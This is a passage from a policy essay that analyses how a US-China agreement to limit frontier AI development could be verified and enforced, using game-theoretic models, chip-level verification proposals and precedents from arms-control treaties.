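Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so none of these figures in months is a forecast. The model makes a pause look easier to keep by assuming that monitors never raise a false alarm and by counting the money spent on inspections but not the secrets they expose. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which Gan acknowledges could make a pause easier to keep. The main result is that each side has less and less time to react to cheating if computing power keeps growing during a pause, and the direction of this result does not depend on the exact numbers. The shrinking reaction time is a serious problem for proposals such as Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would stop frontier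 development from 2035 to 2040.

Monitoring can deter a government from cheating without ensuring that cheating would fail. At the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's example, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. By the same formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

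Gan's model also applies to the dispute over chips. Selling China chips in exchange for a pause would increase its computing power, leaving the United States less time to respond to cheating. Renting it computing power in monitored data centres would do less harm, because the United States could cut off access if it discovered cheating.

Tighter controls could widen the American lead, making cheating easier to respond to but harder to deter. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving what it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Those extra months support McGuire's case. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race has less to gain from an agreement that preserves its weak position, so it has more reason to cheat.

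### Easy steps first

In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said of farm trade that the US and Chinese governments might pick something relatively easy to show results and build trust. It makes sense for AI negotiations to start with an easy step too, such as an exchange of warnings, because a government would lose little if the exchange showed that its rival was unreliable.

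But if the two governments start with easy steps, the economic leverage needed for limits may shrink in the meantime. If China closes the gap in computing power, both sides will also have less time to respond to cheating, so they will need more monitoring. The two governments should therefore begin work on verification during the talks about warnings, long before they agree on any limits.

### Who should compensate whom

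Mallaby assumes that the United States would pay China for an agreement, but which side has a claim to compensation depends on the kind of limit. Under a shared ceiling on capabilities, the leader has to stop while the follower catches up, so the leader loses more and has the claim. If both freeze where they are, the follower gives up its chance to catch up and will want compensation.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study the case in which the leader needs persuading. They model two rival blocs that can either keep an agreement or race. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth *V*, and losing it is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe that ruins both. Let *D* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *P* the chance that a state wins if it breaks the agreement first and there is no catastrophe.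 The agreement is stable if

*V* × (1 − *D*) × *P* < 1

If *V* is 1.5 and *D* is 10 percent, a state will cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 percent. If *V* is 2, a chance of 56 percent is enough. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much more a government values winning than keeping the present balance.

The same calculation shows whether a leader would join an agreement. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race, with *V* at 1.5 and *D* at 10 percent. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, so it refuses an agreement worth 1. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the follower. Aarne and Petrie say that the follower could offer concessions to bring the leader in, but they give no figure. With these numbers, and if the follower loses exactly what the leader gains, any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 would leave both better off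 than racing. But if *V* were 2.5, racing would be worth 2.25 to the two together, more than the 2 they could share under an agreement, so no concession could leave both better off.

A follower like China could offer a long-term supply of minerals, or let inspectors in before the leader does. The minerals give it economic leverage, which will shrink as new refineries open elsewhere. The calculation probably makes agreement look too easy, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather lose to other people than to a machine, which makes racing more attractive than the calculation implies.

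Governments would also have to think about companies. A developer that delays a model loses sales, while a chip maker that gets new licences gains them, so the two may lobby against each other.

### How verification reduces the gain from cheating

In Aarne and Petrie's model, verification works by lowering *P*, the cheater's chance of winning. If the other side discovers cheating almost immediately, it can restart its own programme, and *P* stays close to half. With *V* at 1.5 and *D* at 10 percent, cheating is then worth about 0.68, well below the 1 from keeping the agreement. If discovery comes late enough to give the cheater a 90 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth about 1.2.

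Aarne and Petrie propose to speed up discovery by fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has computed. Governments could use the chips' reports to identify violations and respond themselves, or they could program the chips to refuse forbidden work. Changing the rules programmed into the chips would require the signatures of several governments.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported forbidden work than if they blocked it. Blocking would prevent a government from simply ordering its engineers to ignore the agreement. But if one state found a way around the block, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and that state could build a long lead before they caught up. With chips that only report, the others could respond at once. An agreement based on reporting could also fall apart faster, however,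 because every participant would still have unrestricted chips ready for a race.

Neither arrangement would catch everything. Inspectors could test a random sample of new chips, but if they checked one in a thousand and a state had tampered with a thousand, they would miss all of them 37 percent of the time. A government might also claim to have lost chips in transit that it had moved to a secret data centre. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the processor's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could each supply overlapping parts, so that neither has to trust the other's. All this would take years to build, and it would not cover the chips already in use unless the two governments also registered and inspected those.

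### What should follow a breach

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five security agreements and what happened when states broke them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying the convention because it worried about companies' trade secrets, and AI developers would raise the same objection.

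Inspections do not find everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency can visit nuclear sites, but an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. An AI agreement would similarly need tips from intelligence agencies and laboratory employees, and inspectors to check them.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the nearest precedent for trading verified limits against economic relief. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections, and other countries agreed to lift sanctions. International Atomic Energy Agency reports showed that Iran was complying, but the United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, partly because the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran kept to the terms for a while, then gradually abandoned them. A trade measure that is easy to reverse protects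 the government offering it, but the other side could lose it even while complying, so China would be wise to insist on limits that it could lift just as quickly.

Disputes over other subjects can also end inspections. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but they could no longer confirm each other's compliance. The treaty's complaints commission could not help once Russia refused to meet.

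The terms have to describe something the other side can observe. During Xi's 2015 visit to the United States, both governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies. Kimmel calls this unenforceable because neither trusted the other to judge intent. A rule against training AI "for dangerous purposes" would fail for the same reason. A rule against large training runs in undeclared data centres at least gives inspectors something to look for.

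Responses should start small, because many apparent breaches will be accidents or misunderstandings. A government could first ask for an explanation and then for an extra inspection. If still unsatisfied, it could suspend some trade licences, and only after that resume its own training. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. The governments should settle these steps in advance. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in responding shortens the pause by eight months.

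Suspending a violator's licences uses economic leverage, so it works only while the violator still needs the licensed supplies. The other parties could also resume training, but this stops working once the violator is too far ahead to catch. Military threats might remain effective for longer, but between nuclear powers they are too dangerous to write into an agreement as a penalty.

### An example in three stages

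In one hypothetical negotiation, the United States and China would begin in early 2027 by warning each other of AI incidents, then test each other's models, and only then negotiate limits. Each stage would continue even if the next one failed. The example shows where the talks could break down.

| Stage | What each side does | Where the United States could walk away | Where China could walk away |
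|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Reports serious incidents within a day | After a year of admitting accidents and hearing of none from China | After a new round of chip controls |
| Reciprocal testing | Runs agreed tests and lets the other check the results | If Chinese testers ask how to bring out dangerous abilities | If Washington uses the results to justify a ban on Chinese models |
| Verified limits | Caps training runs, admits inspectors and renews trade licences every three months | If inspectors cannot get into a suspected data centre | If Congress blocks the licences |

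The warning stage needs no trade concessions. Either government could leave without losing much, but it would also gain little, since it would still be exposed to the other's accidents. Meanwhile, engineers from both sides could work on ways to count chips and inspect data centres. The two governments would move to the next stage once each had sent several warnings and received useful answers.

Testing could start with the exchange of methods that Bessent described before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Checking results fairly is harder because China's leading models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed. To make the exchange reciprocal, Washington would have to let Chinese testers query a closed model under supervision, perhaps at an institute in a third country. American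 developers could refuse, and without a law requiring them to take part, this stage might end there. The results would also go out of date with each new model, so both sides would have to keep testing.

Only the stage of verified limits needs economic leverage. Each government would cap the size of training runs and open its large data centres to inspection. Every three months, the United States would renew licences for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, and China would renew licences for its minerals.

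Such licences deter cheating only while enough of the agreement remains for the lost trade to outweigh the gains. Suppose a government gains 2 for every quarter in which it cheats undetected, and loses 1.5 in trade for every quarter that remains after it is caught. If it cheats from the start of a two-year agreement and inspectors catch it after three quarters, it gains 6 and loses 7.5, so it does better to comply. If they take four quarters, it gains 8 and loses 6, so it does better to cheat. With only two quarters left, it gains 2 and loses 1.5 even if they catch it after one. For the licences to keep deterring cheating, the governments would therefore have to extend the agreement while at least three quarters remained.

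American politics may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. Trump opposes global regulation. That would not rule out an agreement between two countries, but he has shown little interest in limits of any kind. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that shifting politics in Washington could strain the wider détente, and the Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections. That gives China another reason to doubt that a promised licence would last.

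Both governments would want a way to leave the agreement without starting a sudden race. The agreement could require six months' notice of withdrawal, during which inspectors would stay in the data centres and the caps would remain in force. Each side would have time to prepare, and a government that expelled the inspectors early would clearly warn the other.
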